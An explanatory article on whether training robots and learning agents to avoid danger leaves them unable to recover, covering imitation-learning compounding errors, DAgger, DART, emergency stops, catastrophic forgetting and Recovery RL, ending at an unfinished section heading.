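# Does teaching agents to avoid danger leave them unable to recover from it?

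## What is the difference between avoiding danger and recovering from it?

An agent avoids danger by keeping out of situations that lead to harm, and recovers from danger by getting out of such a situation before the harm happens. Robots, pilots, self-driving cars and language models all need to do both. Their training often concentrates on avoidance, and an agent that avoids danger well encounters little of it to learn from. The question of whether such an agent can cope when avoidance fails comes up in several fields under different names.

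Engineers usually teach humanoid robots, for example, to walk in simulation, over a very large number of short attempts. *Unified Humanoid Fall-Safety Policy from a Few Demonstrations* (2025) describes the common practice of stopping an attempt when the robot's body sinks below a set height or hits something. The simulator then puts the robot back on its feet, so the robot may take millions of steps in training without ever lying on the ground.

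Skill at walking does little to help a robot get up after a fall. *Learning Getting-Up Policies for Real-World Humanoid Robots* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2025) reports that the usual methods for walking were inadequate for getting up. Walking repeats a left-right pattern in which only the feet touch the ground, while getting up has no fixed rhythm and may involve any part of the body. Feedback is also poorer, because the torso may have to tilt down for seconds before it can rise. At the DARPA Robotics Challenge, a competition run by the US defence research agency, robots fell in 26 of 46 trials, and 25 of those falls required human help.

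### Agents, states and policies

An agent is anything that chooses one action after another during a task. Its state is its situation at a given moment, and its policy is the rule, learned or designed, that it uses to pick an action in each state. Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, writes the policy as π(a | s), the probability of choosing action a in state s. An episode is one run of the task from start to finish, such as a single flight or drive.

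A hazardous state is one from which harm follows unless the agent acts well. A robot that has begun to topple is in a hazardous state, and so is a robot on the floor, if the harm is that a person has to come and lift it. Some hazardous states are dead ends, where no action can prevent the harm. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a car too close to an obstacle, at its current speed, for braking to prevent a collision.

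Recovery in this sense happens before the harm. The word sometimes refers instead to what happens after the harm, which is closer to repair. Li, CH-Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents*, study what a software agent should do once it has caused damage, for instance by installing a compromised update that adds the user's machine to a network of hijacked computers.

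What an agent learns about hazardous states depends on how its policy was trained. In imitation learning, an expert (a person or another program) performs the task while a recorder stores each state with the action the expert took. The simplest method, behaviour cloning, adjusts the policy until it predicts those actions well. With M recorded pairs and a finite set of actions, it minimises the average of −ln π(a | s) over the M pairs. A state the expert never visited adds no term to that average, so training does not directly constrain what the policy does there. Many hazardous states fall into this group, because careful experts visit few of them. The mismatch between the states seen in training and those met in use is called covariate shift.

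Reinforcement learning does not require an expert. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward after each action, and adjusts its policy to raise the expected value of R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …, where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Because the agent generates its own experience, it enters dangerous states, especially early in training. But it does so less often as its policy gets better at avoiding them, and the designer may end the episode as soon as something goes wrong.

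Yang, Ren and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of that ending rule in *Stubborn*, which trained a simulated humanoid to copy recorded human motion. They replaced the usual hard stop with a soft one: while the robot's height was off by more than 25 centimetres, or its orientation by more than 90 degrees, the episode had only a 0.5% chance of ending at each step. At 50 steps a second, this gave the robot about four seconds, on average, to try something. They added no reward for getting up. In a test with 40 violent pushes during one dance, the robot returned to the dance after all 40 when trained with the soft rule, and after 25 when trained with the hard stop. Under a stricter standard for recovery, the figures were 36 and 22. This is one dance and a small number of pushes, and some pushes may have unbalanced the robot without knocking it down. Still, the gap is wide, and changing when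 episodes ended was enough to produce it.

A language model's state is everything in its context so far, and its actions are the pieces of text it adds, some of which may be commands to other software. Developers first train it to predict the next piece of text in a vast collection of human writing, which is a form of behaviour cloning. They then tune it with example answers and with reinforcement learning, often from human ratings. Li and colleagues note that the raters are told to prefer safe outputs, and that most safety methods for software agents aim to stop a harmful action before it happens. Human writing is full of people noticing and correcting mistakes, so these models have probably seen examples of recovery. But the tuning may lack practice at recovering from contexts in which the model itself has already gone wrong.

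### Why counting entries is not enough

The entry rate, p, is the chance per episode that the agent enters a hazardous state. The recovery rate, r, is the chance that an agent in a hazardous state gets out without the harm. If the harm costs C, and an episode contains at most one entry, the expected loss per episode is

L = p(1 − r)C

Suppose an agent enters a hazardous state in 5% of episodes, recovers 80% of the time, and incurs a loss of C when it fails to recover. Its expected loss per episode is 0.05 × 0.20 × C, or 1.0% of C. If avoidance training cuts the entry rate to 1% but also lowers the recovery rate to 10%, the expected loss is 0.01 × 0.90 × C, or 0.9% of C. The loss falls by only a tenth, although the agent enters the hazardous state a fifth as often. Had the recovery rate stayed at 80%, the loss would have fallen to 0.2% of C, so the lower recovery rate cancels seven-eighths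 of the possible reduction.

Avoidance training helps only if it cuts entries into danger by a larger factor than it raises the chance of failing to recover. Here entries fell by a factor of 5 and the chance of failing to recover rose by a factor of 4.5 (from 20% to 90%), so training helped slightly. If the agent had initially recovered 90% of the time, its loss would have risen from 0.5% to 0.9% of C.

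A tester who counts only entries into danger sees the rate fall from 5% to 1% and concludes that the agent is five times as safe. The count does not depend on r, so the tester has no reason to look further. Counting harms would be better, but harms become rare as p falls. A thousand episodes at p = 1% contain about ten entries, which provide little evidence about r.

Published robot scores often measure whether a robot avoids falling, but not whether it can get up. In *Robust and Generalized Humanoid Motion Tracking*, Ma, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared a humanoid controller with and without recovery training, in which about 15% of the simulated robots started in random unstable poses and had three seconds to get up. They counted a motion as successful if the robot completed it without a fall. On ordinary recorded motions, the controller scored 98.4% without recovery training and 98.3%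 with it, although only the second version had practised standing up. On motions such as crawling and breakdancing, where the robot is on or near the ground anyway, it scored 70.5% without recovery training and 90.1% with it. These scores are also based on falls, and the comparison does not include how often the controller without recovery training could get up.

### Three claims that are easy to confuse

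The claim that avoidance training leaves agents helpless can mean that they encountered too few hazardous states in training to learn how to recover. Researchers can test this by comparing agents that differ only in how much time they spent in such states, as Yang and colleagues did with their two ending rules.

It can also make the stronger claim that the agent once knew how to recover and avoidance training removed that ability. Testing this requires measuring r for the same agent, from the same hazardous states, before and after avoidance training, because a low r at the end of training is not evidence of such a loss by itself.

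Practicing recovery might also make an agent worse at avoiding danger, perhaps because it now treats danger as routine. A change in p would show this. Ma and colleagues' comparison shows little sign of it, since recovery training left the score on ordinary motions almost unchanged and reduced falls on motions involving ground contact.

An agent that never learned to recover needs practice at recovering, while one that learned and then forgot needs that practice to continue during later training. If practice raises p, more of it may do more harm than good even when it improves recovery.

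None of these claims follows from the bare observation that an agent recovers badly. Recovery may simply be hard to learn. Fu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *ReLoco*, trained a humanoid to walk and to get up, and the training they describe starts half of the simulated robots from frames of a getting-up motion and pays them for raising the torso. They also trained a version without one ingredient, a reward for moving like the recorded examples. That version followed speed commands most accurately of all and got up in none of 1,250 trials. The full version got up in 96.8%. Each figure rests on a single training run, but the zero is hard to blame on a lack of fallen starts. (The full version also works outside simulation. When people kicked the standing robot over, it got up after all 34 falls in which its controller kept running; another eight kicks set off the hardware's protective shutdown.)

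r can fall even if the agent loses no skill, because it is an average over the hazardous states the agent happens to enter. In the worked example, four in five of the original entries might be mild, with a 97.5% chance of recovery, and one in five severe, with a 10% chance, giving an average of 80%. If avoidance training removes every mild entry and leaves the severe ones, p falls to 1% and r to 10%, as before, but the agent is still equally skilled in every state. Distinguishing this from a real loss of skill requires testing both agents in the same hazardous states.

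### When avoidance alone is right

If a share d of an agent's entries into danger are dead ends, from which it cannot recover, its recovery rate r cannot exceed 1 − d. The loss therefore cannot fall below p × d × C, however good the agent becomes at recovery. Reducing the loss further requires the agent to enter danger less often, which lowers p.

*Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* (Fatemi, Killian and colleagues, 2021), a study of intensive-care patients with sepsis, defines a dead end as a state from which death follows with probability 1, whatever the later treatment. Death has a reward of −1 and everything else has a reward of 0, with no discounting, so the value of a state under the best possible treatment is minus the smallest achievable probability of death. That value is exactly −1 in a dead end, while values between −1 and 0 describe patients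 whom good treatment might still save. Fatemi and colleagues use the same quantity to decide which treatments to avoid. If a treatment has at least an 80% chance of leading to a dead end or straight to death, a policy should choose it at most 20% of the time. They do this instead of searching for the best treatment because hospital records contain too little experimentation to identify it.

In light aircraft, most of the hazard from spins may be of this kind. In a spin, an aircraft whose wings have lost lift corkscrews towards the ground. *The spin training debate rages on 65 years later*, an article from the US pilots' association AOPA, reports a study of 1,771 stall and spin accidents between 1972 and 1997. About 93% began at or below the height at which aircraft circle an airport to land, and the study classed only nine of the rest as recoverable. According to AOPA, most light aircraft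 need at least 1,000 feet to come out of a spin even with perfect technique, so a pilot who enters one on the approach usually has no room to recover. These figures overstate how often spins are unrecoverable, because they leave out every spin from which a pilot escaped.

An agent can avoid danger only while it still has a choice. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (Shaik and Venkataraman, 2026) used simulations in which the dead end can be switched on and off. In one task, agents had to steer past a drain that pulled them inward. When the pull was weaker than the agent's strongest push, no run ended with the agent stuck. When the pull was stronger and the drain was at its largest, nearly all runs did, including those using methods that learn a separate policy for getting back to the start. A controller that knew exactly which states were escapable never fell in, but with the larger drains it never reached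 its goal either. The same kind of knowledge did not help in another task, where a cube started near the edge of a table, already sliding outward, and the robot arm could not reach around to block it. In the hardest setting, the cube was lost in 95% of runs with or without the controller.

The other case for avoidance alone is when the agent enters danger so rarely that recovery hardly matters. How low the entry rate must be depends on exposure. An agent with p = 1% has a 63% chance of at least one entry over a hundred episodes, since 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63, so a rate that is negligible for one laboratory robot may not be for a fleet. Over N episodes, recovery practice that raises r by Δr prevents losses of about N × p × Δr × C. The practice is worthwhile if this benefit exceeds its own harm and expense, which can include accidents during practice. The benefit is smaller when dead ends limit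 Δr or good avoidance lowers p. US regulators dropped spins from the private pilot's flight test in 1949 because they considered prevention better. Landsberg, in *Spin cycle*, defends leaving them out because many experienced instructors believe spin training would cause more accidents than unintended spins do.

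## Why does an agent that copies safe behaviour fail after its first mistake?

Behaviour cloning teaches an agent what the expert does in the states the expert visits. Once the agent acts on its own, its actions determine which states come next, so a small error can lead to a state unlike any in its training data. The agent is more likely to make a second error there, which can take it even further from that data. Most uses of machine learning do not have this problem because the program's output does not affect its next input, as when it labels a series of photographs.

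*An Invitation to Imitation* (Bagnell, 2015) describes the effect in a kart-racing game. A program records the screen images and steering angles while a person drives round the track. A linear formula fitted to those recordings then takes over the steering, and the kart soon leaves the road. The failure starts when the formula steers slightly differently from the driver. The kart moves off the centre of the road, the screen shows a view that was rare in training, and the next prediction is worse. The formula predicts the driver's steering well, and almost as well on recordings held back from training, so it is neither too simple nor merely memorising its training data. Even a very large set of recordings does not fix the problem.

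Tests on held-back recordings miss this, because those recordings also come from the expert's driving. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021) describes an often large gap between a learner's error on held-back data and its performance once it is in control. It traces the first report of the problem to Dean Pomerleau's 1989 work on self-driving. The problem is a form of covariate shift, in which the learner's own actions cause the mismatch between the situations it trained on and the ones it meets.

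### How small errors add up

Ross and Bagnell showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010) that the extra cost can grow with the square of the task's length. Suppose a task has T steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1, and the learner's action differs from the expert's in a fraction ε of the states the expert visits. If the expert always takes the same action in the same state, an upper limit on the extra cost follows in four steps.

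1. Until its first mistake, the learner has done exactly what the expert would have done, so it is still in a state the expert could have reached.
2. The chance that the first mistake comes at step t is therefore at most εₜ, the learner's error rate on the states the expert visits at that step.
3. The error rate on the expert's states gives no information about what the learner does after the mistake. In the worst case it pays an extra cost of 1 at step t and at every later step, or T − t + 1 in total.
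4. The expected extra cost is at most the sum of εₜ(T − t + 1) over all the steps. T − t + 1 is never more than T, and the εₜ add up to εT, so the sum is at most εT².

With ε = 0.01 and T = 100, a learner whose mistakes had no lasting effect would average one mistake per episode. The limit εT² is 100, which would mean failing at every step, but this limit is looser than it needs to be. If the learner has a 1% chance of making its first mistake at each step, and fails at every step from then on, it fails at about 37 steps on average (the sum of 1 − 0.99ᵗ for t from 1 to 100). The growth with the square of T is easier to see at a lower error rate. With ε = 0.001, the same calculation gives an average of 4.9 failed steps in a 100-step episode and 18.8 in a 200-step episode, so doubling the length nearly quadruples the failures.

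These are worst cases, and they depend on step 3, where the learner never recovers. This amounts to treating every mistake as an entry into danger and setting the recovery rate r to zero. If the learner could return to familiar states within five steps of a mistake, each mistake would add at most about 5 to the total cost. The average cost of a 100-step episode would also be about 5, and it would grow in proportion to T.

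Recovery helps an agent less when it happens only by luck. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) cites an example by Kääriäinen in which a program predicts each item of a sequence from the one before. In training, the program sees the correct previous item, but in use it sees its own prediction, so one mistake leads to more until another error happens to reverse it. If the program errs 1% of the time when given the correct previous item, the paper's formula gives about 29 mistakes over a sequence of 100 items.

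### Asking the expert about the learner's mistakes

The learner lacks examples of the expert acting in the states that the learner itself reaches. For short tasks, Bagnell describes a simple way to collect them, using a separate policy for each step. The first policy learns to copy the expert's first action. In a new set of episodes, that policy takes the first step and the expert then takes over. The expert's next actions become the training data for the second policy, and the process repeats for each later step. Every policy trains on the kind of states it will meet in use, so later policies can learn to correct the errors of earlier ones. But a drive with thousands of steps would need thousands of policies.

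Ross and colleagues get a similar benefit from a single policy. Their algorithm, DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), works as follows.

1. Record the expert performing the task, and train a first policy on the recorded states and actions.
2. Let the current policy perform the task, and record the states it reaches.
3. Ask the expert which action it would take in each of those states. The learner's own actions still control the episode.
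4. Add these states and answers to all the data collected so far.
5. Train a new policy on the whole collection.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 for a set number of rounds, and keep the policy that performs best in validation.

In a variant, the expert takes control part of the time in early rounds, so that the first poor policies do not fill the data with states that better policies will never visit. Bagnell notes that keeping the old data also prevents the policy from forgetting situations it learned earlier.

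After enough rounds, at least one of the policies has an expected extra cost of at most about uεT, plus a constant. Here ε is the error rate on the states the learners reached, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost of the rest of the task if the expert takes over right after it.

The formula comes from comparing two episodes. In one, the learner controls the first t steps and the expert finishes the episode. In the other, the expert takes over one step earlier. Their costs differ only if the learner and the expert would choose different actions at step t, in which case the expert has to finish the task from the learner's mistake, at an extra cost of at most u. Moving the handover from the start of the episode to the end, one step at a time, gives T such differences. The learner disagrees with the expert in a fraction ε of the steps, so the differences add up to at most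 uεT.

The size of u depends on the task and the expert. If the expert can recover from any mistake well enough to keep u at 5, then ε = 0.01 and T = 100 give a limit of 5. If one wrong action can ruin the rest of the episode even with the expert in control, u can be as large as 100, which raises the limit to 100, the same as for behaviour cloning. DAgger helps little in such a task because the expert has no useful action to suggest once the learner is in a dead end.

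The ε in this formula may also be harder to keep low than in behaviour cloning, because a single policy now has to copy the expert in a wider range of states. Bagnell describes the guarantee as meaning that either the prediction problem becomes too hard for the learner or one of the policies does well.

### What happened in the 2011 experiments

Ross and colleagues first tested DAgger in the racing game Super Tux Kart, on a track that floats in space, so the kart can fall off at any point. A person supplied the correct steering. A linear formula set the kart's steering five times a second from a shrunken image of the screen. Each of the 20 rounds added one lap of training data, about 1,000 examples.

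Behaviour cloning did not improve with more of the expert's laps, because those laps were nearly all alike and contained little about recovering from mistakes. It fell three to four times per lap on average, according to Bagnell. DAgger's policy almost never fell after five rounds, and never fell after 15. Both methods had the same number of examples from the expert, so the difference came from which states the examples covered. An earlier method called SMILe also trains on states the learner reaches, but picks at random among the policies from successive rounds. It still fell about twice per lap after 20 rounds.

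In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that had full access to the game's internal state and could simulate the future exactly. The learner had only features of the screen, and chose which of four buttons to press. On random stages, behaviour cloning levelled off at a low score, partly because Mario often got stuck against an obstacle. The expert always jumped from some distance away, so its recordings did not include Mario standing right next to an obstacle.

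With DAgger, the learner got stuck in the early rounds and learned how to get free from the planner's answers. Mario travelled an average of 2,980 units per stage when the learner had full control after the first round, and 3,030 when the planner kept a share of the control that halved each round. Ross and colleagues suggest that sharing control may have worked better because the planner sometimes freed Mario, which made the data more varied than a long series of examples from one spot.

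The last test of DAgger was reading handwriting, using about 6,600 words. A program that read each letter separately got 82% of them right. When the program also used the previous letter, and was trained with that letter always correct, it got 83.6% right. DAgger instead trained it on its own guesses for the previous letter, including the wrong ones, and it got 85.5% right. The gain is modest, but the previous guess is only a small part of the program's input, so a misread letter leaves most of the evidence about the next one intact.

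Bagnell also reports that a controller trained with DAgger flew through dense forest nearly as well as a human pilot. In many of its remaining failures, it dodged a tree, lost sight of it, and then hit the same tree sideways while avoiding the next one. More corrections from the expert would probably not have solved this, because the controller had no memory of the trees it had passed.

### Adding mistakes to the expert's demonstrations

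DAgger is harder to use outside a game. Laskey, Lee and colleagues (2017) point out in *DART* that people can find it tedious to supply the corrections and that retraining after every round takes a lot of computing time. A physical robot may also have to enter dangerous states before anyone can tell it what to do there.

The DART method (Disturbances for Augmenting Robot Trajectories) puts mistakes into the expert's demonstrations. While the expert operates the robot, a program adds random noise to the commands. The robot drifts slightly off course and the expert steers it back. The data pair each state with the action the expert intended, so they include corrections even though the learner has never controlled the robot.

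The noise should resemble the errors that the learner will make, but those are unknown until the learner is trained. DART therefore alternates between collecting demonstrations and training a policy on them. After training, it measures the difference e between the policy's action and the expert's in each state. It uses the average of eeᵀ as the covariance matrix of the noise, so the noise is largest in the directions where the policy errs most. DART then rescales the noise to match a guess at the trained policy's total error and collects more demonstrations.

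Laskey and colleagues compared the methods on four simulated movement tasks, with a trained program as the expert. DART performed about as well as DAgger on all four, while behaviour cloning did worse on two, a walking figure and a humanoid. The type of noise mattered, since noise of a fixed size, equal in every direction, performed poorly and led to unsafe policies.

In another experiment, four people taught a real robot to push food boxes and bottles aside and reach a mustard bottle in a cupboard. Each policy learned from 40 demonstrations, the first 10 without noise. When the other 30 also had no noise, the robot succeeded 49% of the time. It succeeded 79% of the time with noise scaled to three times the learner's measured error, and 72% with noise at six times the error. The stronger noise may have been too much for the teachers. With only four teachers, the gap between 72% and 79% could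 be chance, but the improvement over 49% is much larger.

### When longer tasks are no harder to copy

Noise does not help, according to Laskey and colleagues, if the learner can represent the expert perfectly and has enough data. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, worked out how well behaviour cloning can do when a perfect copy of the expert is among the policies available to the learner. If the learner minimises the usual logarithmic loss, and the expert always takes the same action in the same state, then with probability at least 1 − δ the learner falls short of the expert's expected reward by at most

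8R ln(2|Π|/δ) / n

where n is the number of recorded episodes, |Π| is the number of policies the learner chooses from, and R is the largest total reward possible in an episode. T does not appear in the formula. If the only reward is for completing the task, R is fixed, and a longer task is no harder to copy as long as the learner does not need a larger set of policies for it. If every step can earn a reward of up to 1, then R = T and the shortfall grows in proportion to T, instead of T².

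This is consistent with Ross and Bagnell's limit, εT², which contains two factors of T. The first arises because one mistake can make the agent fail for the rest of the episode. Foster and colleagues keep this factor, since their proof also allows the learner to lose everything after one mistake. The second arises because Ross and Bagnell fix the error rate per step, so the chance of a mistake somewhere in the episode can be as high as εT. Foster and colleagues limit that chance directly, and find that it depends on the number of recorded episodes and not on their length. A longer episode gives a wrong policy more opportunities to fail, but it also provides more evidence against that policy during training.

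Suppose the demonstrations reduce the chance of making any mistake in an episode to 1%. The expected loss is then at most 1 for an episode of 100 steps and at most 2 for 200 steps. A 1% chance over 100 steps requires an error rate of around 0.01% per step, a hundred times lower than in the earlier example. The learner makes fewer mistakes, so p is lower, but it is no better at recovering from them, and the calculation still assumes that r is zero.

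The result depends on three conditions. The learner has to use the same parameters at every step, as neural networks usually do. If it learns a separate rule for each step, the loss again grows with T² for tasks with a reward at every step, and DAgger can reduce that growth. The loss also grows with T², in the worst case, if the expert acts partly at random. If even the best available policy copies the expert with some rate of mistakes per step, the loss can again grow with that rate times RT.

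Under the favourable conditions, Foster and colleagues prove that no method of consulting the expert can improve on behaviour cloning for every set of policies, even when u is only 1. Consulting the expert can still help a great deal in particular tasks. They construct a two-step task in which the expert's first action follows a very complicated rule, but the second step offers a way to correct a bad first action that is far easier to learn than the rule. DAgger solves this task after a few episodes, while a learner that has only the expert's recordings needs more of them as the rule becomes more complicated.

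Foster and colleagues also tested their prediction by training neural networks to copy other neural networks. They varied the length of the episodes from 50 to 500 steps and scaled the rewards so that the expert's total stayed the same. As episodes got longer, the learner's shortfall hardly changed in a simulated walking task and became slightly smaller in the Atari game BeamRider. It grew in a task where the network had to close a series of brackets in the right order. They attribute this to the expert, which has to be more complex for longer sequences. In all these tests the learner had the same architecture as the expert, so a perfect copy was possible, but that isn't guaranteed when a robot learns from a person.

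### When small errors grow exponentially

A steering angle or a motor force can take any value in a range, so a learner that copies such actions is nearly always slightly off. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) show in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that these small errors can grow exponentially, even in a stable system, where the effect of any disturbance dies away exponentially both when nobody acts and when the expert is in control. They construct tasks in which a learner can copy the expert's recorded actions with a small error, but its loss when it acts on its own is at least proportional to that error times 1.05ᵀ, up to a fixed ceiling, where T is the number of steps. That factor is about 130 for 100 steps and 17,000 for 200.

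The proof uses two systems that look identical in the demonstrations. In the relevant part of the task, the expert's states vary in only one direction, so the demonstrations do not show how the expert would respond to a push in another direction. The correct response to such a push in one system would be wrong in the other.

In one version of the example, a is the strength of the learner's response to a small error in the unseen direction. Each step multiplies the error by 1.5 + a in the first system and by a − 0.875 in the second. With a = −1.5, the learner removes the error in one step in the first system but multiplies it by −2.375 in the second. The best compromise, a ≈ −0.31, makes the error about 19% larger at each step in both systems. Doing nothing would be safe in either system, but then the learner would not be copying the expert. Copying the expert in the visible direction cancels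 an interaction that had kept the first system stable.

Simchowitz and colleagues also trained policies on a task of this kind. As training went on, behaviour cloning got better at predicting held-out data but worse at the task. Random actions did better than all the learned policies because the system's stability kept the effects of those actions from building up.

The main difference from Foster and colleagues is what counts as a mistake. Their proof relies on the learner matching the expert's action exactly, which is reasonable when there are only a few actions, such as the buttons of a game controller. With continuous actions, a learner can come very close to the expert everywhere and still never match it exactly. By their measure it then makes a mistake at every step, so the proof gives no useful guarantee. Rounding the actions to a fixed set of values makes exact matches possible, but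 the rounding errors can also grow exponentially.

| | Foster and colleagues | Simchowitz and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of copying error | Chance of any mismatch in an episode | Distance between the learner's action and the expert's |
| The learner | Can represent the expert exactly and shares parameters across steps | Smooth, without memory, and either deterministic or with the same noise in every state |
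| The demonstrations | Enough episodes to identify the expert's policy | Too narrow to reveal the right response in some directions |
| Growth with T | None, or in proportion to T | Exponential, up to a ceiling |

Foster and colleagues' walking task also has continuous actions, and they found almost no growth with length. The later result doesn't contradict this, because it shows that bad cases exist but not that walking is one of them.

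Simchowitz and colleagues found that two changes to the policy helped in simulations. One was using a diffusion policy, a type of model whose randomness can differ from state to state. The other was carrying out four or eight actions at a time without checking the state in between, which lets the system's own stability reduce errors before the learner reacts to them. But if the system is unstable without the expert's control, there are tasks in which no method that learns only from recordings of the expert can keep errors from growing exponentially.

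Better data can remove the problem. Simchowitz and colleagues showed that plain behaviour cloning avoids exponential growth in error if the expert's states are spread out enough in every direction and the expert's policy corrects disturbances. Adding random noise to the expert's actions is one way to spread the states, so this result supports the approach behind DART, although they reached it in a different way.

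### Does avoiding danger cause the failure?

In all these results, the agent fails because its training data lacks examples of recovery. A careful expert tends to leave such gaps, but can provide corrections while staying out of danger. In the humanoid task, DART's noise reduced the expert's reward by only 5% during data collection, while the policies that DAgger ran during training earned over 80% less than the expert. The two methods' final policies performed about equally well, so the learner did not need to fail badly in training to learn to correct itself.

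But learning small corrections may not be enough for every hazard. Noise that makes a walking robot stumble produces examples of regaining balance but few of getting up from the floor. The demonstrations have to include the hazardous states the learner will reach, and the expert has to know how to get out of them.

The theory supports only the first of the three claims about avoidance training, that it fails to teach recovery. A policy trained from scratch to copy a careful expert has no recovery skill to lose. An agent that learns by trial and error could lose one, because it may learn to escape danger before it learns to avoid it.

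## Does an agent that learns by trial and error forget what to do in danger?

A reinforcement-learning agent often gets into danger early in training, so it has a chance to learn how to get out, unless its designer ends the episode as soon as danger arises. Even if episodes continue, the agent may forget what it learned as it encounters danger less often. Some designers also add a protective layer that takes control in danger, so the agent gets no practice at recovering.

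### Ending the episode at the edge of danger

In the classic pole-balancing exercise, the episode ends once the pole leans past a fixed angle. Ainsworth, Barnes and Srinivasa studied a general version of this rule, which they call an emergency stop, in *Mo' States Mo' Problems* (2019).

1. Record an expert performing the task several times.
2. For each state s, estimate h(s), the chance that the expert visits s at least once in an episode.
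3. Remove the states with the lowest h(s), as long as the h(s) of the removed states add up to no more than a chosen limit ξ.
4. Train the agent by reinforcement learning, and end the episode with no further reward whenever it enters a removed state.

If the estimates are accurate, the best policy under this rule has an expected reward at most ξH below the expert's, where H is the number of steps in an episode and each step earns at most 1. The expert enters a removed state in at most a fraction ξ of episodes, and being stopped there loses it at most H in reward. This is the loss formula p(1 − r)C with r = 0, since every departure from the expert's usual states counts as a total loss under this rule. With ξ = 1% and H = 1,000, the shortfall is at most 10 out of a possible 1,000.

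In return, the agent has far fewer states to explore. Ainsworth and colleagues removed half the states from a game about crossing a frozen lake full of holes. The agent learned much faster and performed almost as well in the end. Ten recordings of the expert were enough to choose which states to remove. In HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, many agents trained without stops flipped onto their backs and scooted along. Stops prevented this, and agents trained with them learned to run sooner and ran better.

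These tests favor emergency stops. An agent in one of the lake's holes had a 1% chance of getting out at each step, so escape was mostly luck, with little skill to learn. A runner on its back might be able to turn over, but the stops prevent it from trying. Ainsworth and colleagues suggest using stops only for the first phase of training, then continuing in the full environment. The agent could then enter the removed states again, although by that point it may enter few of them.

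### Forgetting disasters the agent no longer meets

In *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016) studied agents that learn to avoid a disaster and later go back to it. Their agents were deep Q-networks, which are neural networks that estimate the total future reward for each action in each state. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate. As the agent gets better at avoiding disasters, disasters make up a smaller share of its training data. Updates for ordinary states can also change the network's estimates for dangerous ones, and there is little data left to correct them. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting.

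Lipton and colleagues demonstrated this forgetting with a very simple game. A player stands on a slope, at a position between 0 and 1, and moves about 0.01 left or right at each step, with some random noise. The reward is the player's position, so it rises to the right, but going past either end is fatal. A good player only needs to go left above some threshold and right below it. The network controlling the player soon learned a good policy, but with more training it began always going right, and the player walked off the top.

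Their remedy is a second network, the fear model F, which predicts the chance of a disaster within the next k steps. It trains on equal numbers of safe states and states that came shortly before a disaster, and the program keeps the dangerous examples however rare new ones become. The first network then learns to predict

r + max Q(s′, a′) − λF(s′)

where r is the reward just received, s′ is the next state, Q is the network's own estimate, the maximum is over the next action a′, and λ sets the size of the penalty. With this change, every agent stopped dying on the slope within 14 runs. Simply replaying past disasters more often did not help. The results on Atari games were mixed. In Asteroids the agent scored higher and lost fewer lives, but in Seaquest it scored higher and lost lives about as often as before.

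A protective layer does not stop an agent from forgetting what to do in danger. *Trial without Error* (2017) describes an agent that learned the video game Pong while such a layer blocked any catastrophic action. The agent kept attempting those actions, so the layer could never be removed. Making the agent's choices less random was not enough to fix this. Attempts became rarer only when the researchers set the learning rate to zero, which stopped the network from changing. This suggests that the agent was forgetting. In an unprotected agent that had already mastered the game, the probability of taking a catastrophic action kept moving between one in a billion and 0.3.

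Most of this evidence shows agents forgetting to avoid danger, which raises p. The slope game comes closer to showing a loss of recovery skill, because a player near the top gets to safety by going left, and the collapsed policy no longer went left. But Lipton and colleagues counted deaths, which depend on both p and r, so they did not measure that loss separately.

The fear model may not preserve recovery skill either, because it stores which states are dangerous but not which actions lead out of them. An agent with a good fear model might avoid danger for so long that it forgets how to escape, whereas an agent that forgets a disaster will run into it again and get more practice.

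### Using a separate policy for danger

A designer can train a separate policy for danger instead of relying on one network for everything. *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) gives the agent a task policy, which pursues the goal, and a recovery policy, which takes over when a violation is likely. A violation, such as hitting a wall or toppling a block, ends the episode.

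1. Collect examples of violations before the task begins. For the navigation tasks, a simple controller steers the agent into the nearest obstacle.
2. Use these examples to train a risk estimate, Q_risk(s, a), and a recovery policy that chooses actions with a low risk.
3. At each step of the task, let the task policy propose an action.
4. If the estimated risk of that action is above a threshold ε, carry out the recovery policy's action instead.
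5. Record what happens, and update the risk estimate and both policies. In the task policy's data, pair the outcome with the action it proposed, even if the recovery policy acted.

The risk estimate satisfies

Q_risk(sₜ, aₜ) = cₜ + (1 − cₜ) γ E[Q_risk(sₜ₊₁, aₜ₊₁)]

where cₜ is 1 if state sₜ is a violation and 0 otherwise, E is the average over what may happen next, and γ is a discount factor for risk. A violation that is certain to happen in k steps therefore has a risk of γᵏ. In one navigation task, Thananjeyan and colleagues set γ to 0.8 and ε to 0.3, so the recovery policy would take over up to five steps before a certain collision (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33, but 0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26). In a maze they used 0.5 and 0.15, which gives only two steps.

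They compared the method with five earlier ones that train a single policy for both the task and safety, and scored each by its ratio of successes to violations. Recovery RL's ratio was 2 to 20 times that of the next best method in six simulated tasks, and 3 times on a real surgical robot that had to steer around obstacles. Much of the benefit came from seeing danger in advance. The method did far worse without the first two steps in a task where a robot arm had to lift a block without toppling its neighbours. The recorded examples for that task covered 20,000 moves, of which 363 ended in a violation, but 1,000 were enough for the method to perform well.

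The remaining violations had different causes in different tasks. The recovery policy was already in control when 83–86% of them happened in the maze and 95–98% in the block-lifting task. On the surgical robot it was in control for none of them, so the risk estimate had missed the danger. A better risk estimate would help the surgical robot most. In the other two tasks, the recovery policy has to improve or take over sooner. Two steps of warning may be too few in the maze.

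Without step 5, the agent rarely succeeded at the task. But because of step 5, when the task policy proposes steering into a wall, its data show the agent turning away. The task policy may learn that such proposals waste time, but it gets little evidence that they cause collisions, and none about how to avoid one at the last moment.

### Which states are already lost?

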